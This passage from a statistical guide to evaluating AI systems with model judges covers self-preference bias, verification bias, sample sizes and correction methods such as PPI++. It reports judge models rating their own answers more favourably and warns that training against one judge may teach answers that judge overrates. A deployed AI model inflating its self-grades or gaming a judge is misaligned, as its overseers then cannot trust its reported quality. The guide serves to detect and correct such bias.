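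The effect also appeared, though more weakly, when the judges scored 90 research proposals from 1 to 10. The "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. Chae and colleagues did not test answers to problems with known solutions, so the size of the effect on those answers is unknown. Still, a pipeline that asks an assistant to "check your answer" in the same conversation labels the answer as the assistant's own, even if nobody intended that.

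### Estimating a track record from feedback

An assistant could estimate its overall record from how users react, instead of grading its answers one by one. *LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 18 models. Each model went through 50 sessions of 50 multiple-choice questions, drawn from 20 subjects such as anatomy and formal logic, and a simulated user responded to every answer. The simulated users were language models that had the answer key. Each played an expert in three subjects, confirming right answers and correcting wrong ones. In the other subjects, it accepted right answers and either accepted wrong ones or sounded unsure.

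The researchers compared each model's estimated accuracy in each subject with its actual accuracy in that session. The profile score is 1 minus the average gap. When given the true figures, all 18 models repeated them exactly and scored a perfect 1.000. Any errors in the other tests therefore came from working out the figures rather than reporting them.

Without any history, 14 of the 18 models did better than guessing 50% for every subject, but some were far off.

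| Model | Actual accuracy | Average error in its own estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.6% | +25.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 41.6% | +20.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.8% | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.4% | −22.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 94.2% | −37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92.8% | −68.2 |

Eleven of the 18 models underrated themselves, including all three Claude models. Routinely subtracting, say, ten points from self-assigned scores would have made these models' estimates worse.

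Fifteen of the 18 models had a lower profile score after reading the session's questions and feedback than when they guessed without them. GLM-5's score fell from 0.904 to 0.568. A follow-up with three models suggests why. GPT-5.5 scored 0.989 when it got a correct label for every answer but 0.715 when the researchers flipped 30% of the labels, so it could tally the labels but could not compensate for the false ones.

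Statistical methods also did poorly. Yin and colleagues turned the feedback into positive and negative labels and compared five ways of estimating accuracy from them. The simplest, which used one overall average for every subject, beat the four subject-by-subject methods on 14 of the 18 models. Small samples probably explain much of this, since 50 questions over 20 subjects leave only two or three per subject. When the researchers pooled all of a model's sessions, the overall average came out ahead on only eight models. It also can't show which subjects a model is weak in.

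Missing feedback lowered scores more than wrong feedback did. With the sessions pooled, counting the positive labels in each subject gave an average profile score of 0.852. Correcting the wrong labels raised it to 0.886. Filling in the missing labels as well raised it to a perfect 1.000, which was guaranteed because the method was then just counting right answers. Real assistants have far more missing feedback because users rate so few answers.

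No people took part in this study, and real users are less predictable than models following a script. Even an accurate record may not predict future work well. In a separate test, a model's past accuracy in each subject predicted its next answers better than a single overall average did in only two of six setups.

### Training self-scores to match a judge

Developers can train a model to predict the score that another model will give it. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B-Base follow each answer with five scores from 0 to 9, for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. GPT-5.4 scored the same answers. The researchers rewarded the model for good answers and for predicting GPT-5.4's scores, then trained it on the scores GPT-5.4 had given. With only 160 different training questions, the average gap between prediction and score shrank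 by 0.25 to 0.66 points, depending on the test. The predictions also moved closer to the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which were not used in the training.

None of this shows that the self-scores match human verdicts, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that all their evaluators were language models. Suppose GPT-5.4 graded the example assistant's answers with the same error rates as the assistant itself. If the assistant learned to predict GPT-5.4's verdicts perfectly, it would still give itself 81%, and its grades would now match those of an outside judge every time.

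Agreement with the two other judges is better evidence, but they may make the same mistakes as GPT-5.4, as judges from different companies did in Arawjo's essay study. Because the training rewards answers that GPT-5.4 scores highly, the model may also learn to write answers that GPT-5.4 rates higher than people would. The judge's old error rates would then no longer apply. To check for this, researchers would need people to grade new answers from before and after the training.

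### Measuring self-preference in a pipeline

The example's team can separate its assistant's self-preference from its general leniency in four steps.

1. **Hide the author.** Give each answer to the judge in a new conversation, with no model name and no phrase such as "your answer". Regrading a few hundred answers with that phrase put back will show how much it matters.
2. **Add a second judge from another model family**, with the same instructions. A sibling model is a poor choice. In the medical study, judges moved their family's answers up by 1.27 places compared with judges from other families.
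3. **Have both judges grade a third model's answers to the same questions.** This model should belong to neither judge's family and be about as good as the assistant.
4. **Send people the answers on which the judges disagree, plus a random sample of those on which they agree.** If there are too many disagreements to check, a random sample of those will do. The reviewers should not see who wrote an answer or how the judges graded it.

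Suppose the assistant passes 81% of its own answers and the second judge passes 70% of them, a gap of 11 points. On the third model's answers, the assistant passes 77% and the second judge 70%, a gap of 7 points. The gap is 4 points wider on the assistant's own answers, and that difference is the estimate of self-preference. With 10,000 answers from each model, the estimate's margin of error is roughly 1 point.

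The first three steps need no human verdicts, but they can't show which judge is right. The extra 4 points might come from good answers that the second judge wrongly fails. Suppose people would judge the assistant's 10,000 answers as follows.

| Judges' verdicts | Answers | People would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 6,500 | 5,200 |
| Only the assistant passes | 1,600 | 500 |
| Only the second judge passes | 500 | 200 |
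| Both fail | 1,400 | 100 |

People would reject 1,100 of the 1,600 answers that only the assistant passes, so most of its extra passes are mistakes. The second judge still can't replace people, because its 70% pass rate is 10 points too high.

The table also shows why people need to check some of the agreements. If they reviewed all 2,100 disagreements and the team trusted the judges on everything else, the score would be 72% instead of 60%, because the judges agree in passing 1,300 wrong answers and failing 100 right ones. The team must also weight the two groups by size. If people checked 50 disagreements and 50 agreements and the team combined the results without weighting them, the score would be about 50%.

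The team's original 100 random answers would contain about 21 disagreements and 79 agreements, enough to show that both judges are lenient. Confirming the self-preference takes many more human verdicts. In this example, the assistant passes 60% of its own wrong answers and 50% of the third model's. With 40 wrong answers from each model, the margin of error on that 10-point difference is about 22 points. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 190 wrong answers from each model, and humans would have to check roughly 475 answers per model to find them.

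## Collecting a small set of human verdicts

The example's team can collect at most 100 human verdicts. What it learns from them depends on which answers people check and what they can see while checking. Mistakes at this stage are hard to undo, because the team can correct statistically for an uneven sample only if it knows how it drew the sample.

### From the question to the record

The team should first write down exactly what it wants to know. "What share of these 10,000 answers would a nurse accept under the attached instructions?" is a better question than "Is the assistant any good?" because it specifies the answers, the reviewers and the standard. The question also affects how many verdicts the team needs, since a sample big enough to estimate one overall rate may be too small to estimate the rate for each part. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in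 LLM Safety* (2026), one person sorted 105 responses into types, and the automated labels matched 69% of that person's. They matched 35 of 38 labels for "compliance", 5 of 27 for "safe help" and none of the four for "source isolation". With only four verdicts, the 95% interval for that last category runs from 0 to about 49%.

A program should pick 100 answers at random from the full list before anyone reads them, and people should then check every answer it picked. Dropping the answers that are hard to judge changes what the pass rate measures. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), which tests models that check AI agents' actions against a policy, discards any case whose proposed label fails human review, and notes that its results apply only to the remaining cases. If the team's reviewers can't decide on 10 of the 100 answers and accept 60 of the other 90, the sample's pass rate is between 60% and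 70%, and reporting only 60 out of 90 (67%) would hide that range.

Reviewers should not see the judge's verdict, its reasoning or any hint that it flagged an answer, because these can sway them, but they still need enough context to decide. For a follow-up check of 100 cases, *AgentPolicyForge* gave its reviewer the policies, the requests and the facts of the session, but withheld the existing labels, the models' judgments and the risk scores. The reviewer in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* saw only the response and a meaningless case number. This hides the judge's verdict completely, but it also hides the question, which a nurse, for example, would need to decide whether a medical answer is acceptable. The team should also mix the judge's passes and failures, since reviewers who receive a batch of failures can guess the judge's verdict.

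Teams often adjust a judge's instructions until it agrees better with people, but they can't then use the same answers to measure how good the judge is. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of the instructions on the same 100 answers, and every version really agrees with people 73% of the time. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the best one will appear to agree about 81% of the time by luck alone. Real versions share many mistakes, so the inflation would be smaller, but the winner's figure would still tend to be too high. The team also can't measure the judge on graded examples that it pasted into the instructions.

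The team could tune the judge on 30 of its 100 answers, then measure it on the other 70. The interval for specificity would widen from 0.26–0.55 to about 0.24–0.58. The estimate of the human pass rate would stay just as precise, because it would still use all 100 human verdicts.

Every calibration record needs details such as the reviewer and the date. The team should also save the version of the marking instructions and the probability that the answer would be picked for review. The team needs a way to prove that the person and the judge saw the same text. In the system-prompt study, the researchers matched each rating to its automated label by a request number and a hash, a short code that changes if the text does.

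### Feedback from users who volunteer it

Free ratings from users can misrepresent how often a model is right, because users may react to wrong answers more often than to right ones. In an invented example, a model gives 6,000 right answers and 4,000 wrong ones. If 1% of users who get a right answer give a thumbs-up, 4% of users who get a wrong answer give a thumbs-down, and nobody else reacts, the model receives 60 thumbs-up and 160 thumbs-down. Only 27% of the feedback is positive, although 60% of the answers are right.

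| Answers that are right | Praise | Complaints | Positive share of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 160 | 27% |
| 80% | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| 90% | 90 | 40 | 69% |

More feedback would not help. With 100,000 answers, the team would have 2,200 ratings and an interval of 25% to 29%, which is far from the truth. The share of positive feedback can also change when the assistant hasn't. If a larger thumbs-up button doubled the rate of praise, 43% of the feedback would be positive.

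The team could correct the figure if it knew how often each kind of user responds. Finding out would require people to check a random sample of answers, including those without feedback. At these rates, only about two of 100 sampled answers would have any feedback, so the response rates would remain very uncertain. The team could instead estimate the pass rate directly from the same 100 verdicts. In Yin and colleagues' simulated sessions, too, missing feedback did more damage than wrong feedback.

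Complaints are still a good way to find faults. All 160 in this example point to wrong answers, so the team can use them to tune a judge, as long as it measures the judge on a random sample.

### Checking only what the judge failed

A second kind of uneven sample comes from the team's own workflow. Suppose people review only the 1,900 answers that the judge failed in the example, and confirm 84% of those failures (again an invented figure). That rate makes the judge look good, but it leaves out the 2,400 wrong answers that the judge passed, which the reviewers never see.

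Medical researchers call this verification bias, referral bias or work-up bias, as *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* notes. It arises when a test's result influences who gets the more reliable examination. A man with a high result on a blood test for prostate cancer will probably have a biopsy, while a man with a low result usually won't, so doctors seldom learn about the cancers the blood test missed. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* reports that a review of 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980 found unrecognized verification bias in 26% of them.

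*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal for 100 of them, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 have cancer. Counting only the patients with biopsies, the scan seems to find 91% of cancers and to clear 58% of healthy people. After correction the figures are 57% and 91%, so the scan is better at clearing healthy people than at finding cancers.

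Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It scales each group back up to its full size. Suppose the team in the example uses 75 of its 100 human verdicts on answers the judge marked as failing and 25 on answers it marked as passing.

| | Checked | People accept | People reject | Estimated right | Estimated wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes (8,100) | 25 | 18 | 7 | 5,832 | 2,268 |
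| Judge fails (1,900) | 75 | 12 | 63 | 304 | 1,596 |

Without the correction, the human pass rate would appear to be 30%, the judge's sensitivity 0.60 and its specificity 0.90. With it, the estimates are 61%, 0.95 and 0.41, all close to the truth. (In medicine the bias usually makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. Here it does the reverse, because people mostly check failures and sensitivity refers to correct answers.)

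The correction assumes that the chance of a person checking an answer depended only on the judge's verdict. It fails if reviewers also picked out answers that the judge had passed but that looked suspicious. It can't work if people check none of the passed answers, because there are no human verdicts on that group to scale up.

When one group has few verdicts, a single verdict can also change the corrected estimate substantially. Each verdict on a pass represents 324 answers in the table, so changing one moves the estimated pass rate by 3.2 points. In Cronin and Vickers's example, finding one missed cancer instead of two raises the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. They also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which about 10% had the reliable examination, few of them people with low test results. The corrected 95% intervals for AUROC contained the true value only 77% of the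 time.

Some projects have good reasons to have experts review only the candidates that a model passes. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) considers this practice in searches for rare scientific solutions. It proposes that the model should first avoid rejecting valid solutions and then filter out as many bad ones as it can. Reviewing only the passed candidates saves experts' time, but they can't tell how many valid solutions the model rejected unless they also check some of its rejections.

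A related problem, which *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls differential verification, arises when every case is checked but some checks are better than others. The paper describes a study of lung scans in which 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal results had the standard examination, while the other 74 were checked against a different standard. An AI team would have the same problem if physicians reviewed the outputs the judge failed and the team counted the absence of complaints as approval of the rest.

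### How many verdicts are enough

If the team wants only the overall pass rate, it can use the standard margin-of-error formula for a proportion. At a true pass rate of 60%, human verdicts on about 92 randomly chosen items give a margin of 10 points either way, about 370 give 5 points, and about 1,000 give 3 points.

A team that plans to correct the judge's score also has to measure the judge's errors. Lee and colleagues suggest about 200 human verdicts for an interval narrower than 0.1, but this is a poor general target, partly because it comes from an unusual case. Their example judge has a specificity of 0.7, so it would pass 30% of answers even if all of them were wrong. The raw score in the example is also 30%, so the corrected score is exactly zero and the interval has no lower half. Their published formula also gives a wider interval than they state. With 100 right answers, 100 wrong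 ones and unlimited judge verdicts, the interval runs from 0 to 0.13, and it takes about 180 of each to get below 0.1.

Lee and colleagues also offer an algorithm for dividing the verdicts between right and wrong answers:

1. Collect a small pilot set, for example 10 answers that people accept and 10 that they reject.
2. Estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from the pilot, adding one success and one failure to each count so that neither comes out as exactly 0 or 1.
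3. Divide the judge's error rate on wrong answers by its error rate on right ones. Call the result κ.
4. With a total of m verdicts and a raw score p, collect m / (1 + (1/p − 1)√κ) right answers and make the rest wrong ones, keeping at least the pilot number of each.

In their simulation with 200 verdicts, this gave shorter intervals than an even split. But they derived the rule for judges whose sensitivity and specificity are both close to 1, and the judge in the example is far from that. If it passes 9 of 10 right answers in the pilot and fails 4 of 10 wrong ones, the algorithm's split is about 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones. A formula from Choi and colleagues that doesn't need this assumption gives 40 right and 60 wrong. The standard error of the corrected score (its typical distance from the true rate) would be about 11 points with the first split, 9 with the second and 9.5 with an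 even split.

Choi and colleagues also point out that finding 60 wrong answers in the example would take about 150 human verdicts, because nobody knows which answers are wrong until someone has checked them. The team can't shorten the search by checking only answers the judge marked wrong, since that would bring back verification bias. A score based on 100 random human verdicts alone would have a standard error of only 4.9 points.

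Jane Paik Kim's *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, from May 2026, starts from the precision that a study needs. The judge grades all N answers in the first stage, and people check a random subset in the second. The researcher first does an ordinary power calculation, which gives the number of human verdicts the study would need if it had no judge. Call this n*. The judge's usefulness enters as R², the squared correlation between its verdicts and people's. Solving Kim's equation for the number of human verdicts gives:

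n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

In one of Kim's examples, n* is 200 and R² is 0.7. With 2,000 judge verdicts, 65 human verdicts are enough. If the researcher can collect 100 human verdicts, 400 judge verdicts are enough. However many judge verdicts there are, the researcher needs at least n*(1 − R²) human verdicts, which is 60 in this case.

The judge in the example helps much less. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the true pass rate is 50% rather than 60%, at the usual 5% significance level, the team would need about 190 human verdicts without a judge. R² is 0.19 in the table of 100 answers, so even with its 10,000 self-verdicts the team would need about 155 human verdicts, more than the 100 it plans to collect.

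The calculation's accuracy depends on the pilot's estimate of R². A sample of 100 answers narrows R² only to between roughly 0.07 and 0.34, which would put the number of human verdicts needed between about 125 and 180. Kim warns that small, overfitted or unrepresentative pilots can produce too high an R² and leave a study with too few human verdicts, and suggests planning with a deliberately low value.

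### Testing whether a judge can replace a person

Teams that want to know whether their judge could stand in for a human reviewer can use the test that Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It needs at least three people and 50 to 100 examples. The test holds out each person in turn and compares the model with that person. Because the model is cheaper, it gets an allowance of 20 percentage points against experts, 15 against skilled reviewers and 10 against crowdworkers. The model passes if, with this allowance, it significantly beats at least half of the people.

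The test needs fewer examples when the head start is larger. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, the best model for each dataset usually passed with fewer than 100 examples, and often fewer than 50, when given a head start of 20 points. With 10 points it typically needed 100 to 150, and on three of the ten datasets it did not pass with any number the researchers tried.

That test needs people who each label many of the same examples. Omar and colleagues removed this requirement in November 2026. Of their 20 datasets, 11 did not meet the requirements of earlier tests. Their version allows disagreement to rise by at most 10% when the model replaces one of three reviewers. In simulations with 100 examples, the test accepted 88% of the models that were more accurate than the people, and with 200 examples it accepted 98%. It accepted fewer than 5% of the less accurate models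 at every sample size.

On real data, the models that passed the test with 300 examples typically needed about 111. This figure doesn't cover models that failed with 300. Tasks with only two labels, such as pass and fail, need more examples. The test is also unreliable when people barely agree with each other, because a model that answers at random can then pass. Omar and colleagues recommend using it only where chance-corrected human agreement is at least 0.2.

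These counts are numbers of examples, so with three human verdicts per example, the team's 100 verdicts would cover only 33. Passing the test would not correct the 81% either. The test shows whether the judge agrees with a group of reviewers about as well as another person would, but it doesn't measure how far the judge's pass rate is from theirs. It also misses any mistake that the judge and the reviewers share.

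### Random, stratified and uncertainty-driven selection

A simple random sample gives every answer the same chance of a human verdict. Stratified sampling first divides the answers into groups, then draws at random within each. The groups can be based on the model's own stated confidence, even if it is unreliable, because they only have to differ in how often the answers are right. The overall estimate is the average of the groups' pass rates, weighted by each group's share of all answers.

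Choi and colleagues tried this on 8,000 multiple-choice answers by GPT-5.5, grouped by stated confidence, using the answer key in place of human verdicts. They compared three ways of dividing 200 verdicts among the groups. Giving every group the same number led to a typical error of 4.56 points. Dividing them in proportion to group size cut this to 2.46. Neyman allocation, which gives more verdicts to large groups and to groups with a mixture of right and wrong answers, cut it to 2.41, but this relied on knowing in advance how mixed each group was. A simple random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points, so the proportional sample was about as accurate as a random sample of 250, and the equal one about as accurate as a random sample of only 75.

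The example shows the same pattern if the team uses the judge's verdict to form two groups.

| Verdicts on passes | Verdicts on failures | Standard error (points) | Worth in random verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 (proportional) | 19 | 4.4 | 124 |
| 84 (Neyman) | 16 | 4.4 | 124 |
| 50 | 50 | 5.3 | 85 |
| 25 | 75 | 7.4 | 43 |

A bad division of verdicts between groups wastes far more of them than a good one saves. The 25–75 split from the verification bias example wastes more than half of the verdicts, even after the correction has removed the bias. Kim's calculations also point to modest gains from checking more answers where the judge predicts people poorly. This saved up to 12.9% of human verdicts when R² was 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other, but barely 2% when the values were 0.6 and 0.3. Equal numbers make more sense for comparing the groups with each other, for example two medical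 specialties, than for estimating one overall rate.

Uncertainty-driven selection sends people more of the answers that the model is likely to have got wrong. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2025), Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues had GPT-4o label texts for politeness, political bias and attitudes to global warming, and state its confidence in each label. As human verdicts came in, they trained a second model to predict GPT-4o's errors from its confidence, and gave texts with larger predicted errors a higher chance of human review. They needed between about 250 and 750 human verdicts, depending on what they were estimating, to match the precision of 1,000.

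The study's largest savings were for estimates other than pass rates, such as how strongly a phrase affects politeness. Its closest equivalent to a pass rate was the share of news articles leaning left or right. For those estimates, 500 selected human verdicts combined with GPT-4o's labels were worth 30% and 64% more than 500 human verdicts alone. With randomly chosen verdicts and the same labels, the gains were 21% and 61%. Selection therefore added little, and some of the difference may come from how much weight each method gave to GPT-4o's labels.

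The method also depends on the model's confidence being correlated with its accuracy, as GPT-4o's was in these tasks. The 13 models in the earlier study of self-evaluation were, on average, almost equally confident when right and when wrong. For models like those, selecting by confidence would add complexity without benefit, and Gligorić and colleagues warn that badly chosen sampling probabilities can make an estimate less accurate than random sampling would.

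Whichever selection method the team uses, the estimate is valid only if the team knows the chance each checked answer had of being selected. It can then weight each human verdict by 1 divided by that chance. Methods that combine human verdicts with the judge's also rely on these chances.

| Selection | Chance of a human verdict | What the team must record |
|---|---|---|
| Random | The same for every answer (1% in the example) | The number of answers checked and the total |
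| Stratified | The same within each group | Each answer's group, the group's size and the number checked in it |
| Uncertainty-driven | Different for each answer, and may change during the study | Each answer's probability at the moment of selection |

The last kind of record is the easiest to lose, because the error predictor changes as new verdicts arrive. Unless the team saved every version of the predictor, it may be unable to work out the probabilities afterward.

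Every answer should have some chance of selection, because otherwise nothing in the sample would represent answers like it. Very small chances are also risky, because a verdict on an answer with a 0.05% chance represents 2,000 of the 10,000 answers, and one unexpected rejection could move the estimated pass rate by 20 points. If the team keeps every chance at 0.5% or higher, half the average, a single verdict can move the estimate by at most 2 points.

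## Combining few human verdicts with many model verdicts

The team in the example wants a single estimate of how often people would accept the assistant's answers, with an accurate margin of error. It has 100 human verdicts and 10,000 verdicts from the assistant on its own answers. Because the assistant is such a weak judge, combining the two sets with one common correction would double the margin of error compared with using the human verdicts alone.

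### Human verdicts alone

The simplest estimate is the share of checked answers that people accept, which is 0.60 ± 0.10 in the example. This estimate doesn't use the self-verdicts, so the judge can't bias it. A method that adds them is worthwhile only if its margin of error is smaller.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Rogan and Gladen published their correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for model judges. It takes the equation for the raw score, p = J × θ + (1 − specificity), and solves it for the true pass rate θ:

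θ = (raw score + specificity − 1) / J

The team measures sensitivity and specificity on its 100 checked answers, takes the raw score from the rest, and gets (0.81 + 0.40 − 1) / 0.35 = 0.21 / 0.35 = 0.60. The variance of this estimate is approximately:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²

Here n is the number of answers that only the judge graded (9,900), and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of answers that people graded wrong and right (40 and 60). The three terms in the brackets are the uncertainty in the raw score, the specificity and the sensitivity. They equal 0.000016, 0.00096 and 0.000285, so about three-quarters of the uncertainty comes from estimating the specificity from 40 wrong answers, and about 1% comes from the raw score.

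The variance is divided by J² because the estimate is divided by J. Here J is 0.35, meaning the assistant's raw score rises by only 0.35 points for each point of real improvement. Converting a raw score back into a true pass rate therefore multiplies every error by 1/0.35, or 2.9, and the variance by 1/0.35², or 8.2. This raises the error in the brackets from about 3.6 points to 10.1, and the result is 0.60 ± 0.20.

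A single answer can therefore shift the estimate noticeably. If the assistant had failed 15 of the 40 wrong answers instead of 16, the estimate would drop from 0.60 to 0.57. For small samples, Lee and colleagues use an adjusted interval that adds one success and one failure to the counts used to calculate each of the judge's error rates. In this example, the interval runs from 0.42 to 0.82.

### Prediction-powered inference

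Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference (PPI) in 2023. It doesn't need the judge's sensitivity or specificity. The team takes the judge's pass rate on the unchecked answers and subtracts the judge's average error on the checked ones:

PPI estimate = 0.81 − (0.81 − 0.60) = 0.60

The same estimate can be written as the human pass rate plus a shift, which is the judge's pass rate on the unchecked answers minus its pass rate on the checked ones. If the judge passed a higher share of the checked answers than of the unchecked ones, the checked sample was probably a little too favorable, and the shift lowers the estimate.

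Plain PPI applies the whole shift, which is too much when the judge is weak. The tuned form, PPI++, multiplies it by a weight λ:

PPI++ estimate = human pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on unchecked answers − judge's pass rate on checked answers)

With λ = 0 the team ignores the judge, and with λ = 1 it uses plain PPI. The best λ depends on how much more often people accept answers that the judge passes than answers that it fails. In the example, people accept 57 of the 81 answers that the assistant passes (70%) and 3 of the 19 that it fails (16%), a difference of 0.55. The best λ is slightly lower, 0.54, because the unchecked answers are also a finite sample. Plain PPI beats human verdicts alone only when the difference in acceptance rates is above about one half, so here it barely helps.

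For pass-or-fail verdicts, the team can get practically the same result by hand. It weights the two human pass rates by how often the judge passes and fails answers overall: 0.81 × 57/81 + 0.19 × 3/19 = 0.60. Begg and Greenes used this calculation to correct for verification bias.

All four estimates are exactly 0.60 because the example's sample matches the full set perfectly, which a real sample wouldn't do. Suppose another random draw contains 62 right answers, and the assistant passes 59 of them and 26 of the 38 wrong ones. This draw is not unusual, but the four estimates now differ.

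| Estimator | Original sample | 95% margin | Worth in human verdicts | Second sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human verdicts alone | 0.60 | ±0.096 | 100 | 0.62 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.60 | ±0.199 | 23 | 0.47 |
| PPI | 0.60 | ±0.093 | 106 | 0.58 |
| PPI++ | 0.60 | ±0.086 | 123 | 0.60 |

With 100 human verdicts and 10,000 self-verdicts, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a less precise estimate than 25 human verdicts alone would. This is because it uses the human-checked answers only to measure the judge's error rates, and leaves out the team's most direct evidence of the pass rate, which is that people accepted 60 of 100 random answers. Leaving this out makes sense when the checked answers come from somewhere else and have a different pass rate, but it wastes information when they are a random sample of the answers being scored.

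### Effective sample size

The "worth" column is the effective sample size, meaning the number of human verdicts that would give the same precision by themselves. For PPI++ it is:

effective sample size = m / (1 − ρ² × (1 − m/N))

Here m is the number of human verdicts, N is the total number of answers, and ρ² is the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's (Kim's R² in the planning formula for human verdicts). For pass-or-fail verdicts, ρ² = J² × θ(1 − θ) / (p(1 − p)), which is 0.19 in the example. The effective sample size is then 123, and it cannot exceed 124 however many answers the assistant grades.

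By the same algebra, the Rogan–Gladen correction has an effective sample size about ρ² times that of PPI++, or m × ρ² / (1 − ρ²), when the human verdicts are a random sample and judge verdicts are plentiful. This exceeds m, so the correction beats human verdicts alone, only if ρ² is above 0.5. To reach that threshold, the assistant would have to mark about 73% of its wrong answers as wrong, rather than 40%.

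Beyond a fairly low number, extra judge verdicts add little precision. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) estimated how many of a search engine's top four results were relevant. With 30 human-labeled queries, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's verdicts on 60,000 queries cut it to 3.50, about what 48 human-labeled queries would give on their own. Those verdicts cost $946, but 3,000 of them would have given nearly the same precision. Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts cut the standard error to 3.86 for $79. Divekar estimates that precision levels off at about 100 judge verdicts per human label, a ratio the example's team has already reached.

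Even a modest gain can be enough to answer a practical question. Divekar used 100 human labels and 8,400 judge verdicts to rank three versions of a production search system, and a live test with customers confirmed the ranking. The judge's uncorrected scores were too high for all three versions by similar amounts, so they could not separate them.

### How the estimators compare in tests

The order in the example holds in general. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, PPI++ with the best weight has the lowest variance of any standard method for pass-or-fail verdicts. Maximum likelihood, which fits the pass rate and both of the judge's error rates together, has the same variance. Plain PPI's variance is higher, and Rogan–Gladen's is higher still unless the judge is perfect.

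They also simulated sets of 2,000 answers with 20, 100 or 200 human verdicts. The PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from plain PPI. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both only 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the PPI++ intervals. With 20 human verdicts, the Rogan–Gladen estimates were noticeably biased.

Their real data came from Chatbot Arena, where they compared Claude Opus 4 with each of three rivals. They kept a random 10% of the human votes, between 41 and 49 per pair, and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge every pair of answers. J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals had these average widths:

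| Estimator | Average width of 90% interval | How often it held the true win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPI++ | 0.27–0.30 | About 90% |
| PPI | 0.35–0.44 | Slightly over 90% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76–0.96 | 100% |

A Rogan–Gladen interval that wide gives almost no information about which model people prefer. Chen and colleagues did not include an estimate from the human votes alone in this comparison. By the ordinary formula, 41 to 49 votes give a 90% interval between 0.23 and 0.26 wide. With judges this weak, counting the human votes would apparently have done at least as well as any of the corrections.

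Lee and colleagues accept that their method can have a higher variance. They prefer it because it stays unbiased when the checked answers have a different pass rate from the rest, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both groups. The team in the example drew its checked answers at random from the set it is scoring, so it does not benefit from this.

### The evalstats guidance

In September 2026, Arawjo released evalstats, a free Python package that applies PPI++ to averages, intervals and nine common statistical tests. The guidance that comes with it has seven steps:

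1. Estimate the effective sample size in advance, using a plausible ρ², and continue only if the gain justifies the work.
2. Tune the judge on answers that will play no part in the correction.
3. Draw the answers for human review at random.
4. Collect at least 30 human verdicts for each model or prompt under comparison. The package reports nothing below 15.
5. Measure ρ² on those verdicts. Aim for 0.4 or more, and drop the judge if ρ² is below about 0.2.
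6. Apply the correction however good the agreement looks.
7. Report the judge, the sampling, ρ², the correction and the effective sample size.

The cutoffs in step 5 come from simulations. At a ρ² of 0.4, adding the judge was equivalent to having 1.57 times as many human verdicts on average, and 1.36 times as many in the worst case. At 0.2, the worst-case gain was only 6%, too little to promise a benefit. The two cutoffs correspond to Cohen's kappa values of roughly 0.6 and 0.43. The example's judge falls below the lower cutoff on both measures, with a ρ² of 0.19 and a kappa of 0.38. By this guidance, the team should report only its 100 human verdicts, or improve the judge and test it again on new answers.

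Plain agreement can't replace ρ² here, because a judge that passes answers at random can still agree with people most of the time while saving no human work.

Step 6 matters because high agreement can make uncorrected scores more misleading. On five-point ratings, Arawjo found that tests on raw judge scores produced the most false findings when weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. Random grading errors obscure small differences, including false ones caused by the judge's bias. A more consistent judge makes fewer random errors, so its bias is easier to mistake for a real effect. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the risk falls as kappa rises, but tests still produced false findings about 37% of the time in one setting with a kappa of 0.81, against the intended 5%.

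In the essay study, six judges' averaged scores differed between topics, although trained raters' scores did not. The correction removed this false finding when 30 essays per topic had human ratings: the corrected test found no significant difference (p = 0.31), with an effective sample size of 47 per topic. Arawjo repeated the analysis 300 times, choosing the 30 essays per topic at random each time. The corrected analysis reported a false difference in 3.7% of these runs, the same rate as human ratings alone.

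If the judge matches people on all 30 checked answers, PPI treats it as error-free, though its true error rate could easily be several percent. For this case, Arawjo suggests adding two invented records to the checked set, one false pass and one false failure, and disclosing them.

### When ordinary intervals fail

The ordinary interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), works well for 60 passes out of 100. It fails when the sample is small or the pass rate is close to 0% or 100%. If people would accept 98% of answers and the team checks 15, about 74% of such samples contain no rejected answers. The formula then gives a pass rate of 100% with a margin of zero.

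Arawjo measured how often 95% intervals contained the true value, using twelve simulated pass rates from 2% to 98% and subsets of real benchmark results.

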